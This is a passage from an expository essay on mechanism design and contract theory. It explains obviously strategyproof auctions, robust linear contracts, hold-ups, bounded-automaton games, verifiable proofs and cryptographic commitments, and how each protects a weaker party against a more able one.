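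The clock auction passes this test. Suppose a bidder values the item at 100. When the price is 70, leaving gives her zero, and staying until 100 can't give her less. Above 100, leaving still gives her zero, while staying risks a loss with no chance of a gain. The sealed auction fails the test because an honest bid of 100 might lose and earn nothing, while a bid of 110 might win at a price of 20 and earn 80. To see that honesty is still best, she has to compare the two bids case by case, holding her rivals' bids fixed.

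Li proved that a bidder who cannot make such comparisons can recognise honest play as best if and only if it is obviously dominant, meaning that it passes the test above. Such a bidder knows which results each of her own choices might lead to, but not how those results depend on what others do. A procedure is called obviously strategyproof when honest play is obviously dominant for everyone taking part.

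A second theorem concerns trust in whoever runs the procedure. In a sealed auction, a bidder who offers 100 cannot tell whether the auctioneer has invented a rival bid of 99, and if he might have, an honest bid may no longer be her best choice. He can also invent rivals in the clock auction, but staying in until the price reaches 100 remains her best choice as long as he keeps the promises she can observe. Li proved that an organiser can carry out a set of rules using only promises that each participant can observe for herself exactly when those rules have an obviously strategyproof version.

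When a procedure's safety is visible from its rules, a participant can ignore much of the complexity behind it. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li 2024) describes how the US Federal Communications Commission bought broadcast rights from television stations in an auction that closed in 2017. The commission made each station an offer, which the station could refuse and stay on the air, or accept and risk receiving a lower one. The offers depended on a hard computational problem about which stations could share a channel, with up to 2.7 million interference constraints. Most stations could not check whether the algorithms were working properly. But a station that valued its rights at $20 million only had to quit once the offer fell below that amount to be sure of either keeping its rights or receiving at least $20 million.

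An organiser's assurance that a procedure is safe is a poor substitute for rules that let participants see this for themselves. Li reports that both the clearinghouse that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals and Google's advertising business once wrongly described their procedures as strategyproof or its equivalent, apparently by mistake. People may also disbelieve a true claim. The clearinghouse has since changed its algorithm and advises applicants to rank jobs honestly, yet 17% of applicants in one survey said they had not done so.

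### What happened in the laboratory

In a 1987 experiment described in Li's survey, John Kagel and colleagues told each bidder what a virtual prize was worth to them and paid the winner the difference between that value and the price. The price matched the theoretical prediction in 76% of clock auctions but at most 20% of sealed-bid auctions, even though bidders played 30 rounds.

Li ran a larger experiment with 144 students in groups of four. Clock auctions were 31 percentage points more likely than sealed auctions to end within $2 of the predicted price. In the first five rounds, the average error was $8.04 in sealed auctions and $3.19 in clock auctions. In the last five, it was $4.99 and $1.77. An honest winner could expect a profit of only about $4, which is less than the average error in sealed auctions even in the last five rounds. Clock auctions also did better in an unfamiliar variant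 where the winner had to beat the other bids by a random amount.

In a simpler task, groups of four students divided four cash prizes in order of priority, with the value of each prize on display. In one version they took turns picking a prize, and in the other they submitted rankings in advance. Ranking the prizes by value is always best, yet 29% of the rankings contained mistakes. Mistakes changed the outcome in 36% of games with rankings and 7% of games with turns. When 404 new students played once for prizes of up to $15, the figures were 40% and 8%.

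Some of the difference may come from presentation rather than the rules. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) replicated the auction experiment in *Obviousness around the clock*. They say in their summary, *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, that learning depends largely on how feedback is presented. According to Li's survey, they also found that people bid more honestly in a sealed auction if its description makes clear that it is equivalent to a clock auction. Other researchers suggest that the mistakes in the prize task partly reflect a dislike of disappointment. These experiments tested people, and AI agents may behave differently.

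The definition also leaves out some kinds of difficulty. Li points out that any multiple-choice mathematics quiz is obviously strategyproof, because the right answer to each question is always best. Someone taking the quiz may still be unable to find the right answer. Similarly, a clock auction protects a bidder who knows what the machine is worth to her, but it doesn't help her discover that the shaft is cracked.

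### Checking the rules by computer

A participant who cannot see that a mechanism is strategyproof might have a computer check it. Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, examine when this is feasible, using "truthful" to mean strategyproof. In general, the problem is extremely hard and can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. A mechanism can be any computer program, and the check has to cover every combination of reports and every possible lie. With 20 participants and 10 possible reports each, there are 10^20 combinations.

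The paper therefore restricts the form of the mechanism. Its test case is choosing where on a street to build a facility when each person wants it close to home. If the facility is built at the average of the reported locations, people can gain by lying. For example, if three people live at 0, 2 and 10, the average is 4, but the person at 10 can move it to 10 by reporting 28. Building at the median, the middle reported location, is truthful, meaning that no one can gain by lying. Here the median is 2, and the person at 10 can change it only by reporting a location below 2, which moves the facility further away.

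Brânzei and Procaccia consider mechanisms written as decision trees. Each branching point compares two reported locations, and each endpoint, or leaf, places the facility at some weighted average of the reports. Comparisons and weighted averages are both linear, so a computer can check whether the mechanism is truthful by solving linear programs, a standard type of problem with fast algorithms. For each person and each pair of leaves, it solves one to determine whether there are locations for which honesty leads to the first leaf, a lie leads to the second, and the lie brings the facility closer to that person. If no such locations exist for any person or pair, the mechanism is truthful. The time needed grows only polynomially with the number of people and the size of the tree.

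Any checker has to read the whole tree. Suppose every leaf but one builds at the first person's location, and the other builds at the average location. That leaf makes the mechanism manipulable, and a checker that skips it will wrongly approve the tree. If the tree is small, finding the leaf is feasible, unlike finding a trap planted in a derivative.

Restricting the procedure to small trees can greatly increase the total distance people travel. The median minimises this distance, but with 101 people its tree needs more than 10^15 leaves. A truthful tree of polynomial size can do worse than the median by a factor that grows in proportion to n/log n, where n is the number of people. Random mechanisms avoid almost all of this increase. Picking one person at random and building at their location gives less than twice the minimum total distance on average, and more elaborate random mechanisms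 with small descriptions can get arbitrarily close to the minimum.

Ferraioli and Ventre (2017), in *Obvious Strategyproofness Needs Monitoring for Good Approximations*, object that this approach only moves the question from the mechanism to the algorithm that checks it. That is true, but many participants can rely on the same checker, as they can on Zuckerman's proof. The form of the check also matters a great deal. The median's tree is far too large to check, but the argument that the median is truthful takes two sentences, and computers can check formal proofs as well as trees.

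Requiring obvious strategyproofness can also lead to worse outcomes. Ferraioli and Ventre prove that in the facility problem with n people, the worst-case total distance under any obviously strategyproof mechanism is at least n − 1 times the minimum. With 11 people, that is ten times the minimum. They recover the best solution by combining payments with monitoring, which makes participants who exaggerate their costs bear the exaggerated amount. For example, if a machine's owner claims that a six-hour job takes ten, the machine must stand idle for the other four. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2018) shows that random checks and fines can make any choice rule obviously strategyproof, but the fines may have to be very large. If some participants cannot be checked, some problems still require checks on a number of people proportional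 to the size of the group.

### How far ahead a participant has to think

Obviously strategyproof play can still be hard to find, as in chess. When White can force a win, the worst result of following the winning plan is a win, and no deviation can do better. The plan therefore passes Li's test, but strong players often miss it because finding it requires looking many moves ahead.

Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan responded with a scale of simplicity, which Li describes. The simplest procedures are those in which the right move is clear even if a participant can't predict her own later moves, such as a posted price that a buyer either takes or leaves. The clock auction requires bidders to look only one step ahead. When the price is 70, a bidder who values the machine at 100 can reason that staying in now and leaving at the next price can't hurt her. She can reason the same way at 71, so she never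 has to plan the whole auction.

*An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2024) uses a stricter test, in which a participant plans her next k moves and assumes the worst about what she will do after that. Suppose the possible values are $1 to $5 and hers is $4. If she plans to stay in at $2 and $3, she might still foolishly stay in at $5 and lose $1, so the clock auction fails the test for someone who plans only one move beyond the current one. Which test is more realistic depends on how far people can trust themselves later, and a bidder who writes down her limit beforehand has less to worry about.

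For procedures that decide only who is in or out, Ferraioli and Ventre prove that their test allows at most k + 2 significant questions to each participant. The quality of the result can drop abruptly as foresight shrinks. With 20 possible values per participant, planning eight moves ahead is enough to match a standard performance guarantee for a broad class of selection problems, but with only seven moves, some of those problems have no mechanism with any guarantee. These are worst-case results, and using fewer, coarser price steps might help where the possible values fall into a few clusters.

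### A safe procedure can still give a bad split

None of these definitions requires that each party get a reasonable share of the surplus. In the facility problem, always building at the first person's location is truthful, easy to check and obviously strategyproof, but it ignores everyone else. Similarly, suppose a workshop offers a machine that costs it 60 to a farmer who values it at 100, at a price of 99. The farmer only has to accept or refuse, and he is right to accept, but he gets just 1 of the surplus of 40.

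In two-party bargaining, simple procedures tend to take the form of a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Li reports a theorem by Tilman Börgers and Jiangtao Li about procedures in which each side can choose well using only its beliefs about what the deal is worth to the other, without guessing what the other believes. In all of them, one side names a price from a permitted set or declines to trade, and the other accepts or refuses. Responding is easy and safe, but the party that names the price has most of the bargaining power.

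One remedy is to let the weaker party name the price. Suppose the farmer thinks the workshop's cost is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 90. A price of p gives him an expected gain of (100 − p)(p − 50)/40, which is highest at 75. The true cost is 60, so the workshop accepts and the farmer gains 25 of the 40 available. By his own estimate, however, he had a 37.5% chance of getting no deal. He also has to stick to a single offer, which may be difficult against a practised negotiator.

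Competition works better if there are several stronger parties. Suppose three workshops with costs of 60, 65 and 80 compete in a descending clock auction for the farmer's order. The second workshop drops out at about 65, and the farmer gains about 35 without knowing anyone's costs. The workshops could agree to drop out early, but the one with a cost of 65 would gain nothing from doing so unless the winner paid it. Li proves that in any obviously strategyproof procedure, no group can deviate in a way that benefits all its members without side payments. So the farmer's main concerns are secret payments and having only one workshop to choose from.

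If there were only one workshop, an outsider who knows its costs could cap the price at, say, 80. The farmer's decision would be just as simple, and he would gain at least 20 if the workshop agreed to trade. But the outsider would need the cost information that the farmer lacks, and a cap below cost would prevent the sale.

Another, more general defence of simple procedures is that complicated ones usually treat weaker parties worse. Li argues in a survey that simplicity can prevent unfair outcomes that arise when some participants are better strategists than others. In the prize experiment, students who submitted a wrong ranking in the one-shot version lost $2.30 on average, though nobody had tried to mislead them. This is a good reason to prefer a simple procedure to a complicated one with similar terms, but a weak reason to accept a price of 99.

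Cut-and-choose and the coin toss secure each side a share as well as safety, because either side could end up with either part of the deal. That works for dividing a farm or dissolving a partnership, but experts and clients can rarely swap roles. For example, a patient who thinks a surgeon's price is too high can't offer to do the operation herself for that price.

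## Contracts that guarantee a minimum when the other side's options are unknown

A client who can't do an expert's job can still choose how to pay for it. Suppose an orchard owner hires a manager who knows far more about growing fruit than she does. She can't watch him work, and wouldn't understand what he was doing if she could. She knows one ordinary way to run the orchard, which brings in 100 in sales in an average year and costs the manager 25 in labour and effort. He may know many other methods, but she doesn't know what they are or how likely he is to know them.

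*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) shows that an owner gets the highest guaranteed minimum from a linear contract, which pays the manager a fixed share of sales. This result assumes that payments can depend only on sales and that the owner can never make the manager pay her.

### Deriving the guarantee

Let y be the average sales from the method the owner knows, c its cost to the manager, and a his share. He can always use the known method and earn ay − c, so he will switch only to a method that earns him at least as much. His costs can't be negative, so his average pay is at least ay − c whatever he does. The owner receives (1 − a)/a for every unit he is paid, so on average she gets at least

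((1 − a)/a) × (ay − c) = (1 − a)(y − c/a).

With a half share, the manager can earn 25 after costs by using the known method, so his pay must average at least 25 whichever method he chooses. Her half must average at least 25 too. She can't count on more, because he might know a method that costs him nothing and brings in just over 50. He would prefer that method, and she would get about 25 instead of the 50 she expected.

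A larger share for the manager leaves her a smaller part of the sales, but it also makes the known method more attractive to him, which rules out more of the bad alternatives. Her guarantee is highest at a = √(c/y), where it equals (√y − √c)². With y = 100 and c = 25, the best share is one half and the guarantee is 25. A share of 40% guarantees her 22.5, and a share of 60% about 23.3. At 25% the guarantee disappears, because the manager would earn nothing from the known method. If he insists on 80%, she can work out that her minimum falls to 13.75.

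The contract also protects her share of the surplus. The manager pays his costs out of his own half, so if neither side would gain anything without the deal, she gets at least half the surplus from whatever method he uses. If he knows a method that brings in 300 and costs him 60, she gets 150 of the 240 surplus and he keeps 90. She doesn't need to know his costs, as she would to judge whether a fixed price gave her a reasonable share.

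### Why other payment rules can leave less

Suppose sales under the known method vary between 60 and 140 with the weather, and no method can bring in more than 200. Each rule in the table pays the manager an average of 50 for using the known method, so the owner also expects 50. For each rule, the table shows the worst method the manager might prefer, ignoring tiny differences that would break a tie.

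| How the owner pays | A costless method he might prefer | Her average result |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all sales | Brings in 50 every year | 25 |
| All sales above 50 | Brings in 200 one year in six, otherwise nothing | 8 |
| 50 if sales reach 60 | Brings in 60 every other year, otherwise nothing | 5 |
| A fixed 50 | Brings in nothing | −50 |

If the manager keeps all sales above 50, he can profit from a reckless gamble while the owner bears most of the losses in bad years. The bonus for reaching 60 gives him no reason to do better than 60. With a half share, he can't gain from sales unless she gains the same amount.

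Carroll's proof covers every payment rule. If a rule guarantees the owner anything, it does so because of some linear relation between her gain and the manager's pay. On a graph of pay against sales, this relation is a straight line that never falls below the rule's payments. If the owner pays him according to the line instead, the known method earns him at least as much as before, and her guarantee is no lower. If the line pays him something when sales are zero, she can drop that fixed amount, which leaves a plain share of sales.

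If she knows several methods, she should base the share on the one with the largest √y − √c, which may not be the one with the largest surplus. A method that brings in 144 at a cost of 64 has a surplus of 80, more than the original's 75, but a share based on it can guarantee her only 16.

The result holds even if the manager has at most one secret method, provided that it could be anything. But if the owner knew all his methods, some other rule would usually be better than a share.

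### What the guarantee depends on

These contracts work only if both sides can measure output. Weighing fruit is easy, but a patient can't measure how much health a doctor has produced. Liability, the rule that an expert must solve the client's problem, also ties the expert's reward to a result, so it too works only if the client can recognise that result.

Output must also include everything the owner cares about. If the manager raised sales by exhausting the soil, he would take half the extra sales and leave her with all the damage. She could subtract damage from sales before calculating his share, but only the damage that somebody measures. A much more able manager probably knows more ways to cause damage that nobody measures.

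Theft is a similar problem. Carroll allows for limited private benefits, which have the same effect as raising the known method's cost by the largest possible benefit. If the manager could gain up to 11 by selling fruit on the side, the owner should act as if the known method cost him 36. She should then offer him a 60% share, which guarantees her 16, the most she can secure. If he could gain 75 or more, no contract would guarantee her anything.

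The owner also needs the right figures for the known method, and the manager must be able to use it. If the method costs him 36 instead of 25, a half share guarantees her only 14, and if it costs 50, the guarantee is zero. When she is unsure of the cost, it is safer to offer a slightly larger share, since 60% loses little if the cost is 25 and does better if it is 36. She shouldn't rely on the manager for the figure, because he could persuade her to offer 70% by claiming a cost of 49.

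Even with the right figures, the minimum is only an average, so she may do worse in a particular year. The derivation also assumes that the manager pursues his own interest competently, so it doesn't protect her if he is mistaken about what his methods will produce.

If the manager can pay in advance, the owner can do much better. She can sell him the year's crop for 75, the entire surplus from the known method, and let him keep all the sales. She then gets 75 whatever he does, and nobody has to measure the sales. Carroll rules this out by assuming that the manager never pays the owner, which is more realistic for a poor tenant farmer than for an investment bank. The manager would also have to accept the risk of a bad year, and the owner would still have to worry about damage to her soil.

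### Extensions and criticisms

Carroll shows that paying the manager a share of output remains optimal if the owner must promise him some minimum expected gain, or if she knows that high output takes some effort. Offering him a choice of several contracts doesn't raise the minimum she is guaranteed.

Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that whenever the best fixed contract gives the manager a positive share, the owner can guarantee herself more by choosing the share at random. Suppose the orchard owner offers one quarter with probability 40% and one half with probability 60%, and the manager sees the offer before choosing his method. If he has only the known method, she may get nothing when she offers a quarter but gets 50 when she offers a half, for an average of 30. If he also has the costless method that brings in 50, she gets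 37.5 or 25 respectively, which also averages 30. Intermediate cases don't bring the average below 30, so she is guaranteed an average of 30, compared with 25 from a fixed half share.

Randomising between two shares works because no single set of secret methods is worst for her at both. It requires that the manager's options not depend on the draw, and that she be content with an average over draws. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) proves that the advantage of randomising can be arbitrarily large, even if she knows only one useful method. So a simple share is the best possible protection only among contracts without randomness, though the minimum it guarantees is unaffected.

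An owner who hires the same manager every year might also learn from what he does. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) finds that which contracts she should offer depends on how she revises her view of what else he might do. Under one way of revising it, she can do no better than offer Carroll's contract every year.

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) explains that linear contracts also give the best guarantee when the owner knows more, namely the cost and average output of every method, but not how widely the results vary. However, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that in this setting the worst-case shortfall of linear contracts from the optimal contract grows in proportion to the number of methods available.

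Planning for the worst case can also be too cautious. An owner with good reason to think that disastrous methods are rare might choose a rule with a lower minimum and a higher average. According to *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), Carroll doesn't put much weight on a literal reading of the model, and sees its main contribution as showing how a linear contract can provide a guarantee with very little information. Because the guarantee requires so little information, such a contract is also useful to a weaker party.

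### Problems that only one side has thought of

Many contracts specify a product instead of a share of the results, and the product may turn out to be the wrong one. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) models a buyer and a seller who start from a standard design, knowing that it may be unsuitable but not in what way. Either can put effort into finding out before they sign. A party that discovers the right design can't charge for the discovery, because describing the design already gives it to the other party.

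Suppose a workshop's standard machine costs 60 to make and is worth 100 to most farmers. On one farm in five, the ground is too soft and the machine is worth only 60 unless the workshop fits wider wheels. The wheels cost nothing extra if fitted from the start, but cost the workshop 10 if fitted after delivery. The farmer and the workshop bargain equally well and split every gain in half.

If the problem emerges after delivery, new wheels add 40 in value at a cost of 10. The workshop takes half the gain of 30, so the farmer pays 25 for the change, which is the cost of 10 plus 15. Economists call this a hold-up, because the workshop profits from the farmer having already committed himself. Both sides know it could happen, so they agree on a price of 76 for the standard machine instead of 80. The farmer gains 24 if the machine suits his land and loses 1 if it doesn't, for an average gain of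 19, the same as the workshop's.

Suppose only the workshop realises that the ground is too soft. If it says so, the two sides agree on the right wheels at a price of 80, and the workshop earns 20. If it keeps quiet, it earns 16 on the sale and 15 on the later change, or 31 in total. Its silence costs the farmer 21, because he loses 1 instead of gaining 20.

The discount of 4 partly compensates farmers for this risk, but they get it only because they know something may be wrong. A farmer who never suspected a problem would pay 80 and gain only 15 on average. Tirole's buyer knows the odds that he has missed something, though not what it is. A real client facing a much more able party may not know those odds.

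Careful reading protects the farmer, but it can leave the two sides worse off overall. Suppose he can spend 3 on studying the design and be sure of spotting any problem. Studying it avoids a late change costing 10 on one farm in five, so it saves 2 on average, less than the 3 he spends. He still has a reason to do it, because at a price of 76 it would raise his average gain from 19 to 20.2.

If the workshop expects him to study the design, his willingness to buy the standard machine shows that he has found nothing wrong, so it drops the discount and the price returns to 80. He then gains 17 after paying for his research. If he stopped studying the design, he would average only 15 at that price. He would do better if he could convince the workshop that he never studies designs. Tirole concludes that a buyer does best when he is bright but the seller doesn't know it.

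Reading isn't always wasteful. If the late change cost 38 instead of 10, the workshop would gain almost nothing from a hold-up. It would earn 17 by keeping quiet and 20 by speaking up, so it would disclose the problem. Tirole finds that buyers in such cases tend to investigate too little, because they bear the whole cost of investigating but share the benefit with the seller.

By the same arithmetic, a contract could remedy hold-ups by obliging the workshop to make later changes at cost. The price would then be 79, and the workshop would earn 19 by hiding the problem and 20 by disclosing it. Studying the design would save the farmer an average of only 1.8, so he wouldn't spend 3 on it, and both sides would average 19 again. The farmer doesn't have to foresee what might go wrong, but he needs a way to check what the change really cost.

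### How much greater ability is worth in repeated play

Some game theorists model a player's strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and measure the player's ability by the number of states. The machine's current state determines its move, and the opponent's move then determines its next state. A machine with more states can respond to longer and more complicated patterns.

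In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, each player shows heads or tails. The stronger player wins a point from the weaker if the coins match and loses a point to the weaker if they don't. A weaker player who chooses at random breaks even on average, while one who follows a predictable pattern can lose every round. But a machine with n states can't produce new random moves forever, so a large enough opponent should eventually be able to predict its moves.

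*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) works out how many states an opponent needs to gain a lasting advantage over a player with n states. If the opponent has Q(n) states and ln Q(n)/n tends to zero as n grows, the long-run result approaches the value of a single round, which in matching pennies is a draw. So an opponent with n² states, or even n^100, has almost no long-run advantage when n is large.

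The weaker player secures this result by tossing n coins in advance and repeating that secret sequence forever. Each time the sequence restarts, the opponent's machine is in one of its Q(n) states. From any given state, the chance that the opponent does noticeably well against a random sequence shrinks exponentially with n. Unless Q(n) also grows exponentially, there is probably no state from which the opponent does well.

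Ben-Porath shows that an exponentially larger machine can win by identifying which n-state machine it is facing and then playing the best reply. This holds the weaker player to what it could secure if the opponent saw each of its moves in advance. In matching pennies, the weaker player loses every round once it has been identified. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, proves that in an equivalent game the winner needs at least about 2^n states, but not vastly more. A machine that is sure to beat every 30-state machine would therefore need at least about a billion states.

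A weaker player whose memory grows only slowly may still prevent an opponent with unlimited memory from gaining an advantage. *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall* (Neyman and Okada, 2009) shows that a player can secure the value of a single round by remembering a number of recent rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number played. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the memory required. If the multiple of the logarithm is too small, however, the player can guarantee no more than a fully predictable player could.

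These encouraging results apply to a narrow kind of contest, in which the weaker player knows every possible move and payoff and can work out the right odds for playing each move. A real client may not know what moves the other side has. Ben-Porath also measures how complicated a strategy is to carry out, but not how hard it is to find.

### When rigidity helps the weaker side

A limited player can sometimes profit from its limits if there is a surplus to share. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), Gilboa and Samet match an unlimited player against a finite automaton that can always get from any of its states to any other, so no early move leads to permanent punishment. They prove that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best against every such machine, which is roughly to learn how the machine works and then play the best reply. The weaker player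 can count on this and pick a machine against which the best reply is generous to the weaker player, which they call blackmail.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the weaker player uses a machine that alternates between cooperating and defecting, as long as the opponent cooperates every time. If the opponent defects, the machine defects until the opponent has cooperated twice in a row, then restarts the alternation.

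An opponent who complies alternates between 3 and 0, averaging 1.5. If he defects when the machine cooperates, he gets 4 and then two zeros, averaging about 1.3, and if he always defects, he ends up with 1 per round. So he complies, and the machine averages 3.5, more than it would get from steady mutual cooperation. The machine needs only three states, and it has the advantage because nothing he says can change its behaviour.

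Rigidity does not help the weaker player in a zero-sum game, because that player has no cooperation to withhold. Gilboa and Samet prove that in such games an unlimited player can hold any finite automaton to the minimum payoff it can guarantee itself.

Learning how a machine works also takes much longer when the machine can reward and punish. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* describes machines for the Prisoner's Dilemma that defect until the opponent plays a secret sequence. For any strategy the opponent uses, some 31-state machine of this kind has a sequence that the opponent won't play in the first billion moves. In matching pennies, by contrast, a fast strategy can beat any finite automaton after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the automaton's size. The paper also proves that against some fast programs for the Prisoner's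 Dilemma, no computer program, however powerful, scores within one point per round of the best reply.

People and organisations can make themselves rigid by adopting rules. A pension fund might have a rule that it buys only derivatives that use a certified arrangement of assets, or that it pays for advice only with a share of measured returns. If a bank can still make a profit on those terms, its best response is to offer them, and the fund's staff don't have to out-argue its salespeople.

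But the bank must believe that the fund won't make exceptions, which is easier to establish when a machine applies the rule than when a committee does. The fund will also miss good deals that its rule doesn't allow. And the bank may prefer to lose this fund's business, because it may have thousands of other clients who would adopt the same rule if they saw it work. Gilboa and Samet's unlimited player doesn't have this concern, because it faces a single opponent.

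## Proofs supplied by the stronger party, and rival experts

A pension fund could relax a rigid buying rule if the bank had to prove that each deal was sound. The bank would do the hard work of producing the proof, and the fund would only have to check it.

The simplest such proof is a certificate. Suppose a farmer has 30 plots of land to sell and 30 buyers. Each buyer wants one plot and has made an offer for every plot. The farmer's agent proposes a matching that brings in 900,000 and claims that no other brings in more. There are about 2.7 × 10^32 matchings, far too many to try. But the agent can write a number beside each plot and each buyer so that two conditions hold:

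- For every plot and every buyer, the two numbers add up to at least that buyer's offer for that plot.
- All 60 numbers add up to 900,000.

Any matching uses each plot and each buyer once, so its offers can't total more than 900,000. The farmer only has to check 900 small sums and one long one. Suitable numbers exist whenever the agent's matching is the best.

This certificate rules out a better matching, but nobody knows an equally short way to rule out a trap planted in a derivative. The certificate also covers only the offers the farmer has seen, so every sum would still come out right if the agent withheld one.

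### Proof by questioning

Questioning can sometimes establish a claim that has no short written proof. Suppose a merchant sells two kinds of seed that look identical to a farmer, and charges more for one. The farmer secretly tosses a coin to decide which kind to show the merchant, asks him to name it, and does this twenty times. A merchant who can't tell the seeds apart has about one chance in a million of getting every answer right. If the merchant gets them all right, the farmer knows that the seeds differ, but not whether the expensive kind grows better.

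Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) traces the early research, which led to the theorem IP = PSPACE. Under this theorem, a sufficiently powerful prover can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any yes-or-no question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that took. The verifier asks random questions, and a prover who starts with a false claim almost always has to make further false claims, until he makes one that the verifier can check herself.

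In principle, then, a seller could convince a buyer that a derivative contains no trap. But the known general methods require the seller to do a calculation that covers every possible trap, and an honest seller can't do that any more than the buyer can.

### Who writes down what "fair" means

A proof establishes an exact statement, so someone first has to define "fair" exactly. That is easy if a fair deal is one that leaves the weaker party no worse off than no deal. It is also easy if "fair" means a reasonable share of the surplus, once the two sides agree on a rule for splitting it. But if it means the price an equally able buyer would have paid in a one-off negotiation, nobody has a formula for that.

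A proof has to rule out hidden harms one at a time. A bank might prove that a product never loses more than 10% in any scenario on a list, but the list might leave out the bank's own bankruptcy. If the bank writes the statement to be proved, it can choose one that its product happens to satisfy. So the weaker party needs someone on its own side to write the statement, which takes much of the expertise it lacks. Many clients could share the cost of writing it, as with a standard lease.

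Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, acknowledge that some claims can't be formalised, either because doing so would take too many resources or because the claims concern the spirit of a law. They concentrate on individual rationality and strategyproofness, two properties that economists broadly agree how to define.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Brânzei and Procaccia made strategyproofness checkable by restricting mechanisms to small decision trees. *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) allows far more complicated mechanisms, but the designer has to supply a formal proof. The designer writes a program that calculates a participant's gain, then compares a run in which the participant reports honestly with one in which they may report anything. The proof has to show that the participant never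 gains less by being honest. Finding the proof may take original research, but any participant can then have a computer check it quickly and doesn't need to understand it.

Their main example is a procedure that turns any decision-making algorithm into a mechanism in which honesty is best on average, if the other participants are honest and their preferences follow a known distribution. Automatic tools proved all but three of the necessary steps, and the researchers proved the rest by hand with other proof software. One proof covers every algorithm a designer might plug in. The proof relies on some standard facts that are assumed and that someone has to review, such as that if one payoff is never lower than another, its average is at least as high.

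Participants may not believe such a proof. Barthe and colleagues cite interviews with parents in Denver and New Orleans, where officials had told families to rank schools in their true order of preference. Many parents had heard the advice, but few trusted it. A formal proof might not have helped, since parents who distrust a school district have little reason to trust proof-checking software it supplies. They would need a checker from someone else, and evidence that the district was running the program covered by the proof.

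More explanation may not help either. Canetti and colleagues cite an experiment by Pablo Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov in which people were more honest when told only that a procedure was strategyproof than when also told how it worked.

### Proving something about hidden terms

The poet Goethe once wanted to find out how much a publisher valued one of his works. As Canetti and colleagues retell the story, he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and invited the publisher to bid. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that much.

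Cryptography can replace the lawyer. In a scheme by Canetti and colleagues, the seller writes her price in binary and locks each digit separately. Both sides know two numbers, g and h, and a large prime q. To lock a 0, she raises g to a secret random power, divides by q and publishes the remainder. To lock a 1, she uses h instead of g.

With small numbers such as g = 2, h = 3 and q = 23, both 2^5 and 3^2 leave a remainder of 9 when divided by q. A buyer who sees 9 can't tell which digit it hides, but a seller who knows both powers could later claim either. If q has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a feasible way to find the second power, so the seller has to stick to the digit she committed to.

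The buyer then says what the item is worth to her. If the price is no higher than that, the seller unlocks the price and they trade. Otherwise, the seller proves that the price is higher without revealing anything else about it. Suppose the price is 6 (110 in binary) and the buyer's value is 4. The seller has to show that the price is at least 5 (101). She can do this by showing that, for each 1 in 101, the price has a 1 in the same place or in a place further left where 101 has a 0. A standard procedure lets the seller prove that at least one of several locked digits is a 1 without revealing which.

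A seller can also prove that honesty is a buyer's best strategy under rules she keeps hidden. Suppose she sets one price for a half chance of getting an item and a second price for the other half. A buyer states how much he values the item. If half that value is at least as high as both prices, he buys both halves and is certain to get the item. If it reaches the first price but not the second, he buys only the first half. Otherwise he gets nothing. If the prices are 30 and 50, honesty is always best. If they are 50 and 30, a buyer who values the item at 90 gets nothing by being honest, but he can claim a value of 100, get the item for 80 and gain 10. Canetti and colleagues prove that honesty is always best exactly when the first price is no higher than the second, and the seller can prove that her prices meet this condition without revealing either one.

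Their general theorem extends this to any mechanism and any property with a reasonably short proof. It assumes certain problems are hard to compute, and in the price example this assumption protects only the buyer. The locked digits stay hidden however powerful the buyer's computer is, but a seller who could compute the second power could wait to hear the buyer's value and then unlock whatever price suited her. The seller also must not choose g and h, because she could make h by raising g to a power she knows. A stronger party with a better algorithm than anyone suspects could therefore cheat the weaker party.

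The secrecy also mainly benefits the stronger party. In an extension to contracts, an employer pays an agent a fixed share of net revenue and proves that the pay is worth the effort, but the agent never learns the share. Canetti and colleagues mention that an employer could use this to hire several agents without letting them compare terms. Comparing terms is one of the few ways a weaker party can learn the going rate, so such a proof could leave the agent worse informed than an ordinary contract would.

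The same tools could also let the weaker party check its share of the surplus, which it usually can't do. A workshop selling a machine for 80 could lock in a figure for its cost and prove that the price is at most 20 above it. A farmer who values the machine at 100 would gain 20 by buying it, so he would know that he was getting at least half the surplus. But the workshop could lock in an inflated figure, so an accountant would have to vouch for it.

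### Paying for honesty instead of checking

Azar and Micali pay the expert in a way that makes the honest answer the most profitable, so the expert doesn't need to supply a proof. They set the payment with a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a forecast according to what happens.

Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her gearbox has a probability q of failing within a year. At the end of the year she pays him 1 − (1 − q)² if it has failed and 1 − q² if it hasn't. The table shows his payment when the true probability is 0.7.

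| Reported probability | Payment if it fails | Payment if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

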